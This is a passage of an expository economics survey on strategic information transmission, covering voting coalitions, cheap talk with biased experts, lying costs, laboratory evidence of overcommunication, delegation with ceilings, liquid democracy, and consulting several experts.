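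Such failures are possible when candidate 0's lead in committed supporters (29% in the example) is larger than the matchers' lead over the nonmatchers (1%) but smaller than the share of uninformed nonmatchers (30.6%). A majority as large as two-thirds can lose. But the same electorate has another equilibrium, in which candidate 0 wins with 64%. The bad equilibrium would disappear if more than 15% of voters learned the state.

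Ali, Mihm and Siga (2024), in *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, describe a related failure. When voters are unsure who gains from a policy, other people's support can make them suspect that those people are gaining at their expense. A majority may then vote against both its preferences and its information.

Opposed groups can also organise. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, consider landlords and tenants voting on a housing tax that may raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax only if it raises rents, and tenants only if it lowers them. Suppose the larger group makes up a share α of a large electorate and everyone's signals are right with probability p in both states. If its members vote for the option their signals favour, their preferred option gets αp of all votes in either state. The smaller group can give all its votes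 to one option, which will be the wrong one for the larger group in one of the two states. The larger group is therefore safe only if αp is above one half, that is, if

α > 1 / (2p).

The larger group must make up more than 83% of the electorate when signals are right 60% of the time, and more than 56% when they are right 90% of the time. If signals are more reliable in one state than in the other, a number M replaces p. M is the probability of the more common signal overall in the state it indicates, divided by the sum of that signal's probabilities in the two states.

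Below the threshold, no equilibrium withstands coalitions. If the tenants all vote for the tax, the landlords shift their votes against it, and the tenants then do better by switching sides. Deng and colleagues design another voting procedure that sometimes works with a smaller majority, but prove under mild assumptions that no procedure works when the two groups are too close in size.

These thresholds assume that coalitions can be of any size. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) limits how many voters can coordinate. If the limit is low enough, there is a stable equilibrium in which even a bare majority gets what it would want if it knew the state. When the two groups are almost equal in size, the minority in this equilibrium splits its votes evenly between the two options, so they cancel out. A large enough coalition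 of minority voters would gain by voting together instead.

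## How much does an expert with different interests reveal?

A committee can outvote a member whose interests differ from everyone else's, but a decision maker who depends on a single expert may have to act on advice she cannot check. Economists call such advice cheap talk: messages that are free to send, bind no one and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an expert whose bias is not too large can still convey some information, but only in rough categories, which become coarser as the bias grows.

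### Why full honesty unravels

In the standard example, the state w is a number between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. The expert knows w and sends a message to the decision maker, who then chooses an action a. She wants the action to equal w, while he wants it to equal w + b, where b is his bias. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they want:

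- decision maker: (a − w)²
- expert: (a − w − b)²

The expert might be a department head who knows what budget a project needs and always wants slightly more than the finance director would give.

Suppose b is 0.08, the state is 0.50 and the decision maker believes any number she hears. The expert then reports 0.58 and gets what he wants. If she learns to subtract 0.08 from every report, he does better to report 0.66, and a larger discount leads him to exaggerate more. The same happens with any code that gives each state its own message, because the expert in state w would rather send the message for w + b. Full honesty is therefore never an equilibrium when b is positive.

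### Why an interval can be credible

Vague statements leave less room for small exaggerations. If the expert can say only "low" or "high", he may want slightly more than the action that follows "low" but still truthfully say "low", because the action that follows "high" would be far too much.

Suppose he names only the interval that contains the state. The decision maker's best action is then the midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the expert must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise he would misreport some states close to it. Let the boundary be t, with an interval of length L below it and one of length L′ above it. The midpoints are t − L/2 and t + L′/2, and the action he wants, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

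t + b = t + (L′ − L)/4, so L′ = L + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, and the expert is least precise about high states. If there are N intervals, their lengths add up to 1 only if the first has length

1/N − 2b(N − 1).

This length has to be positive, so the largest possible N is the smallest integer that is at least

−1/2 + (1/2) × √(1 + 2/b).

With a bias of 0.08 this expression is 2.05, so the expert can distinguish at most three intervals:

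| State | Length of interval | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 0.013 to 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.180 |
| 0.347 to 1 | 0.653 | 0.673 |

In state 0.30 the expert wants an action of 0.38. Telling the truth gets him 0.18, which is too low, but the next action up, 0.673, is further from 0.38. In state 0.347 he wants 0.427, which is equally far from both actions.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria have this interval structure under much more general assumptions about preferences and probabilities. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist.

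### Both sides lose

With N intervals, the decision maker's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra loss because their lengths differ. For a bias of 0.08 and three intervals, the terms are 0.0093 and 0.0171, for a total loss of about 0.0263. Without advice, she would choose 0.5 and lose 0.0833 on average.

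The loss of information hurts the expert as well as the decision maker. She knows his bias and matches her action to the average state given each message, so her actions are not too high on average. His expected loss is hers plus b², or 0.0327 in the example. If he could commit to telling the truth, she would lose nothing and he would lose only b², or 0.0064. Both would be better off, but she has no reason to believe such a promise, because he would want to break it once he knew the state.

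The table shows the most informative equilibrium for different biases.

| Bias | Intervals | Length of the longest | Decision maker's loss | Expert's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.146 |

Even small biases do surprisingly large harm. For small b, the decision maker loses about b/3 if she decides herself after hearing the expert, but only b² if she lets the expert decide, so delegation is a serious alternative.

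An expert with a bias of 0.25 or more reveals nothing. If he used the message "low" only for states extremely close to 0, the decision maker would respond to "low" with an action close to 0 and to "high" with an action close to 0.5. In state 0, an expert with a bias of 0.25 wants an action halfway between the two, and in every higher state he prefers "high". With a larger bias he always prefers "high", so "low" is not credible.

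### More than one equilibrium

The formula for N gives the maximum number of intervals. There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number, down to a single interval, where the expert conveys nothing. The expert has no reason to send informative messages if the decision maker ignores them, and the decision maker has no reason to heed uninformative ones. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when the two have identical interests.

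With a bias of 0.08, the decision maker loses 0.0833 with one interval, 0.0272 with two and 0.0263 with three. The expert's loss is higher than hers by the same amount in each case, so before he learns the state they both prefer three intervals. Sobel and Crawford considered this a good reason to expect the most informative equilibrium. But most of the benefit comes from the second interval, so a pair who can only distinguish "low" from "high" lose little compared with a pair who use three intervals.

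*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of theory and experiments, describes another argument for the most informative equilibrium. Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel proposed rejecting any equilibrium in which an expert in the lowest state would rather prove the state. In state 0, the expert in the example wants an action of 0.08. If he could prove the state, the action would be 0, missing his target by 0.08. With one interval the action misses his target by 0.42, with two by 0.09 and with three by 0.073, so only the equilibrium with three intervals passes the test.

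The theory still does not determine what each word means. An equilibrium in which "low" means high and "high" means low works just as well, as long as both sides understand it.

### Noise, lying costs and evidence

An unreliable channel can sometimes carry more information than a reliable one. Blume and colleagues give an example by Roger Myerson with two equally likely states. In state 1, the expert wants the decision maker to know the state. In state 2, he would rather she believe it is state 1 than learn the truth, but he most prefers the cautious action she takes when she learns nothing. Direct messages convey nothing here. Suppose instead that his only message is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time, and that he sends it only in state 1. If it arrives, she knows the state. If it doesn't, the probability of state 2 is two thirds, and she is still willing to take the cautious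 action. He therefore gets his favourite action in state 2 by sending nothing, and both do better on average than with direct messages.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) drops the assumption that experts can lie without consequence. An expert may fear an audit, need time to falsify the accounts or simply dislike lying. In one version of the model, an expert who claims that the state is m when it is w incurs a penalty of k(m − w)², where k measures how heavily lies are penalized. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, the expert exaggerates in almost every state, but each low state leads to a different claim, so the decision maker can infer the true state. In high states, the expert runs out of room to exaggerate and makes the highest possible claim.

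When the expert's bias is 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing. But suppose k is 1, so that he dislikes a false claim as much as an action equally far from the one he wants. Solving Kartik's equations then shows that the decision maker learns every state below about 0.66 exactly, and her expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.003. The expert still exaggerates in these states, although he dislikes lying and does not deceive her. In state 0.30, he claims 0.52 and she correctly infers 0.30. If he claimed 0.30, she would infer 0.13, because she expects him to exaggerate.

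Verifiable evidence can have an even stronger effect. Kartik traces this research to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, which assume that an expert can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the expert always wants the highest possible action. If he stayed silent in every state, the decision maker would choose 0.5, so he would do better to show his evidence whenever the state was above 0.5. The average state when he stayed silent would then be 0.25, so he would also disclose every state above 0.25, and so on. In the end he discloses everything, and the decision maker treats silence as the worst possible news. She can also respond to a vague statement by assuming the lowest state that fits it.

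This result requires that the expert can prove every state and that the decision maker knows he can. If the expert might have no evidence, his silence is a weaker sign that he is hiding something.

### Do people reveal more than the theory predicts?

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students in a laboratory at UCLA. In each round, a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most if the action matched the number, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Both knew the bias, and no two people were paired more than once.

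The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the participants did. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Bias | Numbers the sender can distinguish in theory | Number and message: theory / observed | Message and action: theory / observed | Number and action: theory / observed |
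|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all five | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1 or 3 from 5, 7 or 9 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 from the rest | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | none | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when the bias was larger. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on what they heard, than in the most informative equilibrium, a pattern economists call overcommunication. With a bias of 4, senders claimed "9" in 57% of rounds, and the number was 9 in only 28% of those. When they claimed "1", the claim was true 61% of the time.

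The extra information did not help the receivers. With a bias of 4, they earned an average of 65.8 points per round, while ignoring every message and always choosing 5 would have earned them 71.6. Senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages could still have helped the receivers. In one session of 31 rounds, the best response to the senders' actual behavior would have earned 76.6 points per round, while believing every message would have earned 58.2. A decision maker can therefore benefit from a biased expert's excess honesty, but only if she knows how much to discount the expert's messages.

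Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, observed similar overcommunication among participants in Taiwan. Blume and colleagues describe a market experiment in which sellers could make unverifiable claims about quality. Trade increased, but mainly because gullible buyers paid too much. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, report that language models in the expert's role also reveal much more than the equilibrium allows.

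### Why people overcommunicate

Cai and Wang favour limited strategic reasoning as the explanation. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. Senders one level up expect to be believed and add their bias, so with a bias of 4 they report 1 as "5", 3 as "7" and anything higher as "9". Receivers at that level undo the exaggeration as far as they can. At the next level, senders always say "9" and receivers always choose 5.

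Cai and Wang could classify the behaviour of 24 of their 32 participants as senders. Only two were truthful, while eight added their bias, ten always said "9" and four gave the best response to receivers' actual behaviour. Much of the extra information therefore probably came from people who lied predictably. A model in which people hold correct beliefs but make random mistakes also fits the communication patterns fairly well. Simple deference to experts seems a less likely explanation, because the results hardly changed when senders had imperfect information.

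People may also dislike lying, as in Kartik's model, or care about the person they are advising. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) compared these explanations in an experiment with 240 participants. In the main version, two senders worked as a team and wrote down what they expected the receivers to do and why they favoured a message. About 85% of messages were the most profitable choice given what the sender expected receivers to do. Concern for earnings appeared in 95% of the senders' written reasons, and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6%. Senders were no more honest in rounds that counted towards the receivers' pay, which suggests that altruism was not an important cause.

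This is good evidence that people can send honest messages without honest motives, but it does not rule those motives out. Because 93% of the true messages were also the most profitable, either honesty or profit could explain most of them. Participants also reported the result of a private dice roll, where they could earn more by lying and did not have to predict anyone else's response. Those who reported the roll truthfully avoided false messages in the advice game 89% of the time, compared with 75% for those who lied about it. The two groups differed most clearly in how often they sent a vague but literally true message, so some people may avoid outright lies without wanting to be fully informative.

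It is unclear whether overcommunication would last as players gain experience. Cai and Wang found no trend towards equilibrium over 31 rounds. In an earlier experiment that Blume and colleagues describe, senders became more self-serving over 40 rounds but still conveyed some information at the end. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, studied two competing senders whose biases the receiver did not know. Over time, the senders exaggerated more and communication broke down.

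## When is it better to let a biased expert decide than to ask for advice?

A decision maker who asks a biased expert for advice keeps control, but the expert tells her only part of what he knows. If she lets him decide, he uses everything he knows but chooses what suits him. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that she does better by letting him decide unless their conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty about the state.

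### Accepting the bias or losing the information

In the standard example, the decision maker wants an action equal to the state w and the expert wants w + b. If he decides, she loses exactly b². If she takes his advice and he can distinguish N intervals, her expected loss is again

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

Advice conveys information only if N is at least 2. The second term is then at least b², and the first is always positive, so delegation is better whenever advice conveys any information.

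An expert with a bias of 0.25 or more reveals nothing when asked for advice, so a decision maker who doesn't delegate must choose 0.5 uninformed, at a loss of 1/12. Delegating gives her a smaller loss as long as the bias is below √(1/12), or about 0.289. She should therefore delegate to an expert whose bias is between 0.25 and 0.289, even though his advice would be useless to her.

Delegation does so well because credible advice is vague. With a bias of 0.01, the expert's vaguest credible message narrows the state only to an interval covering 26% of all states. If he decided for himself, he would miss the decision maker's target by only 0.01. He prefers delegation too, since he then gets exactly what he wants.

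Dessein also considers two compromises. The decision maker could let the expert decide but keep a veto, which usually makes her worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. She could also give the decision to an intermediary whose interests lie between hers and the expert's, and who asks the expert for advice. In the standard example, this doesn't help when the expert's bias is 0.08. But when the expert's bias is 0.25, an intermediary with a bias of 0.125 reduces her loss from 0.0625 to 0.052.

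A decision-maker who keeps the decision can also benefit from an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official garbles the information before passing it on, which gives the junior official less reason to distort it. For some range of biases, the minister does better this way than by delegating.

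### Letting the expert choose up to a ceiling

Taking advice is a restricted kind of delegation. With a bias of 0.08, the expert's three messages lead to three actions, so he is in effect choosing from a list of three. A decision maker who could commit in advance to a list could offer the same three actions and do just as well. She can usually find a better list, because the actions on it no longer have to be the ones she would choose after hearing the expert's message.

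Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterise the best list and prove that it is an unbroken interval when the expert's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the decision maker's. Bengt Holmström had proved this for the standard example in 1977. If the bias varies a great deal with the state, the best list may not be an interval. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, cite a result of this kind by Melumad and Shibano, in which it has only two actions.

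In the standard example, the expert always wants too much, so she needs only a ceiling, such as a spending limit. Let the ceiling be c. The expert reaches it in every state above c − b, and the average of those states is (c − b + 1)/2. The best ceiling equals this average, because it is the action she would choose herself if she knew only that the state was above c − b. Solving for c gives

c = 1 − b.

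She still loses b² in every state up to 1 − 2b. In the states above that, which have a total probability of 2b, the action goes from b too high to b too low, and her average loss is b²/3. Her expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

The table compares her expected loss for three biases.

| Arrangement | b = 0.08 | b = 0.20 | b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides without advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
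| She decides after hearing advice | 0.0263 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 |
| The expert decides freely | 0.0064 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
| The expert decides up to the ceiling | 0.0057 | 0.0293 | 0.0540 |

When the bias is small, most of the gain comes from letting the expert decide, and the ceiling adds little. The ceiling matters more when the bias is larger. At a bias of 0.30, full delegation is worse than deciding uninformed, but delegation with a ceiling is still clearly better. Delegation with a ceiling stops being useful only at a bias of 0.5, when the ceiling has fallen to 0.5 and the expert has no real choice.

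### What the comparison assumes

The decision maker has to know the expert's bias to set the ceiling and to judge whether full delegation is worthwhile. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption that the bias is known unrealistic for AI systems.

The example also limits how much harm the expert can do, because he always wants an action within b of the right one. A hostile expert might instead want the action 1 − w, which is high when it should be low. Letting him decide would give the decision maker an average loss of 1/3, four times the loss from deciding without any information, and a ceiling of 0.92 would hardly reduce it.

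The decision-maker must also be able to commit to leaving the expert's decision in place. If an expert with a bias of 0.08 is allowed to decide and chooses 0.58, she can infer that the state is 0.50 and will want to change the action. If he expects her to do so, his choice is only a message, as in cheap talk. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority In Organizations* that this is the normal situation inside a firm, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision.

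A decision maker who deals with experts repeatedly can make a credible promise not to interfere. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a long-lived decision maker who faces a series of short-lived experts. They find that the best arrangements resemble common organisational ones, including centralised decisions and delegation up to a threshold.

Finally, much of delegation's advantage depends on there being many options to choose from. If a jury can only convict or acquit, an expert's advice amounts to recommending one or the other, and a jury that always follows it reaches the same verdicts as one that lets him decide. Advice may even be better if the jury has its own evidence to combine with his.

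### Who takes the trouble to become informed?

So far we have assumed that the expert knows the state from the start. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, instead let both sides choose how much effort to put into learning it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager with formal authority but too many projects to study may give her subordinate real authority by approving whatever he proposes, because she would probably choose worse without him.

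In their model, a decision maker and an expert choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. She learns all the payoffs with probability d and he learns them with probability x, and a higher probability costs more effort. Suppose each gains 1 from their own favourite project. On average, his favourite is worth α to her and hers is worth β to him, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Before the cost of effort, she can expect

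- d + (1 − d)xα if she has formal authority
- xα + (1 − x)d if he has it.

If she has formal authority, his knowledge matters only when she has failed to learn the payoffs herself, so a small increase in x is worth 1 − d per unit to him. If he has formal authority, the increase is worth more, 1 − βd per unit, because she can no longer overrule him. Delegation therefore leads him to investigate more and her to investigate less, because her knowledge now matters only when he has learned nothing.

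Suppose that α and β are both 0.6 and that effort costs him 0.625x² and her d². Delegation then raises his chance of being informed from 53% to 74% and lowers hers from 34% to 13%. Her expected payoff after the cost of effort rises from 0.433 to 0.459. But if his favourite project is worth only 0.4 to her, delegation reduces her payoff from 0.354 to 0.312, because she gets too little from the projects he finds, even though he still works harder.

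Aghion and Tirole conclude that a decision maker should keep control of matters she already knows well, because she has little need for the expert's initiative there. They also find that an expert whose interests differ sharply from hers may withhold information that would help her investigate, for fear that she will use it to overrule him, which she cannot do if the decision is his.

Delegation can make an expert lazier if he already knows of a project that is good for him and bad for the principal, because he can choose it without investigating anything. Aghion and Tirole suggest excluding that project in advance, or letting the principal veto it if its payoffs become known only later.

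Ball and Gao apply a similar idea to the list of permitted actions. An uninformed expert with a bias of 0.08 would choose 0.58 in the standard example. If the list has a gap around 0.58, he does worse by staying uninformed, so he has a stronger reason to find out the state. When the bias is small, the best list has both such a gap and a ceiling.

A small bias can even be useful here. An unbiased expert who has learned nothing would choose 0.5, as the decision-maker would, so ruling out that action hurts her as much as him. If the expert is biased, ruling out his favourite guess hurts her less. Ball and Gao prove that, for some levels of effort needed to learn, she prefers a slightly biased expert to an unbiased one.

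### Delegating votes within a group

Members of a group can also delegate to one another. Under liquid democracy, each member either votes or gives her vote to someone else, who may pass it on together with any others he has received. The German Pirate Party has used this system. One often cited advantage, noted in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018), is that not everyone has to study every question. Delegation also gives more competent members more votes, so it could in principle approximate the log-odds weights without anyone calculating them.

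Delegation can leave too many votes with too few people. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, give an example in which one member is right 80% of the time and everyone else two thirds of the time. All the others know this member and no one else, so they all delegate to her. The group is then right 80% of the time, whatever its size. If everyone voted directly, it would be right 83% of the time with five members and 96% with 25.

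Kahng and colleagues prove that the problem is general when each member decides whether to delegate by looking only at the people they know. They set two modest requirements, that delegation should sometimes improve the decisions of large groups by more than some fixed amount and that any harm it does should disappear as groups grow. No such way of delegating meets both requirements, even if members delegate only to people more competent than themselves.

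A delegation rule that sometimes helps must lead some member to delegate with positive probability when she knows, say, three people more competent than herself. Kahng and colleagues construct a large group in which many members are in that position and all know the same three people. If those three are all wrong, the group is wrong, and the probability of this does not fall as the group grows. If everyone voted instead, the group would almost certainly be right.

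A central authority can avoid this by limiting how many votes one person may receive. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) studies ways to reduce the largest voting weight, after real systems had produced "super-voters" with enormous numbers of votes. In the German Pirate Party, a linguistics professor received so many that, according to Der Spiegel, his "vote was like a decree". However, Kahng and colleagues mention evidence that people with many delegated votes have used them reasonably in practice.

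Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* that votes need not become so concentrated. In their model, any member can delegate to any other, and the choice of delegate is partly random. In one version, each member delegates with a fixed probability to a randomly chosen person who is more competent. They prove that the largest share of votes held by one person then almost certainly shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and that delegation has probabilistic versions of both properties. The disagreement is largely about whether people would choose many different delegates or the same few. If many people delegated to a single famous expert, the group would be closer to Kahng and colleagues' example.

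### Do people delegate too often?

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested delegation when everyone knows who the experts are and all members want the right answer. They first proved that some equilibrium with delegation is always better than having everyone vote. A member whose signal is barely better than a coin toss gains by delegating, so having everyone vote is not an equilibrium. The best combination of strategies is an equilibrium, by McLennan's argument, so it must include some delegation.

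In the first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, tried to find out which of two boxes contained a prize. Groups of five had one expert and groups of 15 had three. Experts received a signal that was right 70% of the time. The other members' signals were right between 50% and 70% of the time, and each member knew how accurate her own signal was. In some rounds these members could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain.

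The table shows how often the group should be right in theory, with the share of non-experts who should delegate or abstain in brackets.

| Group | Everyone votes | Best equilibrium with delegation | Best equilibrium with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, 1 expert | 71.7% | 73.1% (22%) | 72.4% (40%) |
| 15 members, 3 experts | 83.2% | 84.3% (16%) | 84.9% (40%) |

Delegating votes to the expert can improve decisions only slightly, and the gain is easily lost if members delegate too often. In a group of five, two delegated votes give the expert a majority. The expert then decides alone and is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than if everyone had voted. If members delegate 22% of the time, the expert gets a majority in about 20% of decisions. If they delegate twice as often, it happens in more than half.

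Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained at close to the predicted rate. In groups of five, even members whose own signals were right at least 65% of the time delegated in 37% of cases but abstained in only 9%.

The effect on the groups' decisions was harder to measure, because delegation and voting by everyone led to the same decision more than 70% of the time. Mooers and colleagues therefore used the participants' choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and compared the two methods on the decisions where they differed. Voting by everyone was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of 15. The most likely margin in groups of five was modest, with voting by everyone right in 54% of the decisions where the methods differed and delegation right in 46%.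 Abstention did slightly better than voting by everyone.

The second experiment gave no exact percentages, because they might have encouraged participants to compare themselves only with the expert. 550 people recruited online watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether a small fraction of them was drifting left or right. The experts were the participants who had recently been most accurate, and groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. Delegation was again much more common than abstention. Voting by everyone did better than delegation in 87%, 97% and 95% of simulated experiments for the three group sizes, respectively.

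Participants in the second experiment overrated the experts. In the easier version of the task, they thought the experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%. This cannot explain why they delegated more than they abstained, because the difference remained after accounting for these beliefs. Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget that others may be delegating too. Delegation would always be right for a member alone with a better informed expert. Someone who considers abstaining is more likely to think about who will vote instead.

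Delegation becomes riskier when members' goals differ. Mooers and colleagues consider a group of three in which each member may want either the right decision or the wrong one, and everyone knows which the expert wants. A member who shares the expert's goal can advance it by delegating, but the expert then has two of the three votes, which leaves the third member with no influence. If the like-minded member abstains instead, the third member can still force a tie. Before members know their own goals, delegation and abstention are equally good for them on average.

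## Does consulting several biased experts help?

A decision maker who cannot fully trust one expert can seek a second opinion. How much she gains depends mainly on whether the experts are biased in the same direction. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied two biased experts who both know the state of the world and give advice one after the other. They found that consulting both experts is no better than consulting one if their biases run in the same direction, but that it helps if their biases are opposed.

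### Experts who lean the same way

In Krishna and Morgan's model, the second expert hears the first one's advice before he speaks, and everyone knows both biases. Suppose both experts want a higher action than the decision maker does, and she acts on the lower of their two reports. Neither expert can raise the action alone, but if the first exaggerates a little, the second will repeat the exaggeration because he wants a higher action too. She then has to discount even what they agree on, and full honesty breaks down, as it does with one expert.

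In an earlier version of *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) give an example of two experts with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. In one equilibrium with both experts, the decision maker learns which of four intervals contains the state. The longest covers 66% of all states, and her expected loss is 0.025. If she consults only the less biased expert, the best equilibrium also has four intervals, but they are more equal in length. The longest covers 40% of states, and her expected loss is 0.008. Krishna and Morgan prove that adding the more biased expert never improves on the best she can do with the less biased one alone. Before the state is known, even the more biased expert would prefer that she not consult him.

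If both experts report at the same time, acting on the lower report makes honesty an equilibrium, because neither expert can change the decision by exaggerating while the other is honest. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit this observation to Krishna and Morgan and extend it to decisions with several dimensions. But both experts can do better if they exaggerate together. Suppose their biases are 0.08 and 0.12, and both overstate by 0.08. The first expert then gets exactly the decision he wants, and the second misses his target by 0.04 instead of 0.12. As long as the decision maker keeps believing the lower report, neither expert has a reason to return to reporting honestly.

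Consulting more experts with a similar bias doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (Wolinsky, 2002) considers several experts whose preferences are similar to each other's but very different from the decision maker's. If she cannot commit to how she will use their reports, and they cannot talk to each other, she learns nothing useful.

Each expert reasons much like a pivotal voter. Suppose five experts each hold one piece of evidence about a project. The decision maker wants to approve it if at least three pieces are favourable, while the experts want approval if at least one is. If the others report honestly, the report of an expert with unfavourable evidence affects the decision only when exactly two of the others have favourable evidence. Two favourable pieces are enough for him to want approval, so he reports that his is favourable too. When all five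 reason this way, the decision maker learns nothing from their reports.

### Experts who lean in opposite ways

An expert who wants a lower action has a reason to expose another expert's exaggeration. Suppose two experts have biases of +1/3 and −1/3. Each is too biased to reveal anything if the decision maker consults him alone, but together they can reveal a good deal in the following equilibrium.

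The upward-biased expert speaks first. If the state is 2/3 or more, he names it, and otherwise he says only that it is below 2/3. When he names a number m, the decision maker chooses m if the other expert agrees and m − 2/3 if the other expert objects.

- If m is the true state, the downward-biased expert wants m − 1/3, which is exactly halfway between the two actions, so he is willing to agree.
- If m is too high, m − 2/3 is closer to what he wants, and he objects.
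- An objection brings the action down to 1/3 or less. When the first expert admits that the state is below 2/3, she chooses 1/3, the average of those states. He therefore never gains by exaggerating.

The decision maker learns the exact state when it falls in the top third of possible states, and her expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.025. If she instead let one of these experts decide, even with the best possible ceiling or floor on the decision, her expected loss would be 0.062.

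This requires that the expert who speaks last is not too extreme. If his bias were −0.6, for example, he would prefer an action of 0 to the action that matches the true state in every state, so he would object to true claims as readily as to false ones. Krishna and Morgan show that consulting both experts has no value if both are extremists or if an extremist speaks last.

Equilibria of this kind can also be fragile, because they rely on harsh responses to disagreement. Suppose two experts with biases of +0.08 and −0.08 report simultaneously, and the first says 0.51 while the second says 0.50. The decision maker doesn't know who is wrong. To deter both from lying, she has to choose an action of at least 0.66 or at most 0.35, because anything in between would reward one of them for lying. An honest mistake of 0.01 would therefore move her action at least 0.15 away from the right one. Meyer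 and colleagues look for equilibria in which small disagreements lead to small punishments.

### Asking each expert about something else

A decision-maker can more easily exploit differences between experts' biases when the decision has several dimensions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that the decision-maker can then typically learn everything two experts know, however large their conflicts of interest.

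Suppose a minister has to set spending on hospitals and on schools. Two advisers know what both need, but the health adviser wants 0.3 too much for hospitals and the education adviser wants 0.3 too much for schools. She can ask the health adviser only about schools and the education adviser only about hospitals. If the health adviser's report makes school spending wrong by e, his total loss is

0.3² + e².

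The first term is the loss from not getting the extra hospital money. Nothing the expert says about schools can change it, so he does best by making e zero, however large his bias. In general, the decision maker lets each expert influence the action only in directions at right angles to that expert's bias.

According to an earlier version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, a decision maker can learn what the experts know if their ideal points are linearly independent, losses are quadratic, and reports are simultaneous. With two experts and two dimensions, their biases must not point along the same line for this to work. If both experts wanted extra hospital and school money in the same proportions, the decision maker could trust neither about the total.

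The method also requires that the decision maker be free to act on the experts' answers. Meyer and colleagues point out that it fails when a constraint such as a fixed budget limits the possible policies, or when the decision maker is unsure which way the biases point. They give an exact condition for experts to be fully honest in such cases, which depends on the position of the edge of the set of possible policies relative to the possible biases.

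Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea in a laboratory with two questions that each had two possible answers. Participants got more information from two senders than from one. How much they got depended on whether a sender's interests matched theirs on one of the questions, and on how many different messages the senders could use.

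### Rivals with evidence

Courts also rely on opposed parties, but these parties can produce documents and witnesses. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant evidence. A sophisticated decision maker who knows the parties' interests may not need competition, because she can assume that any evidence a party withholds is unfavourable to that party. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the favourable case by saying that everything is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

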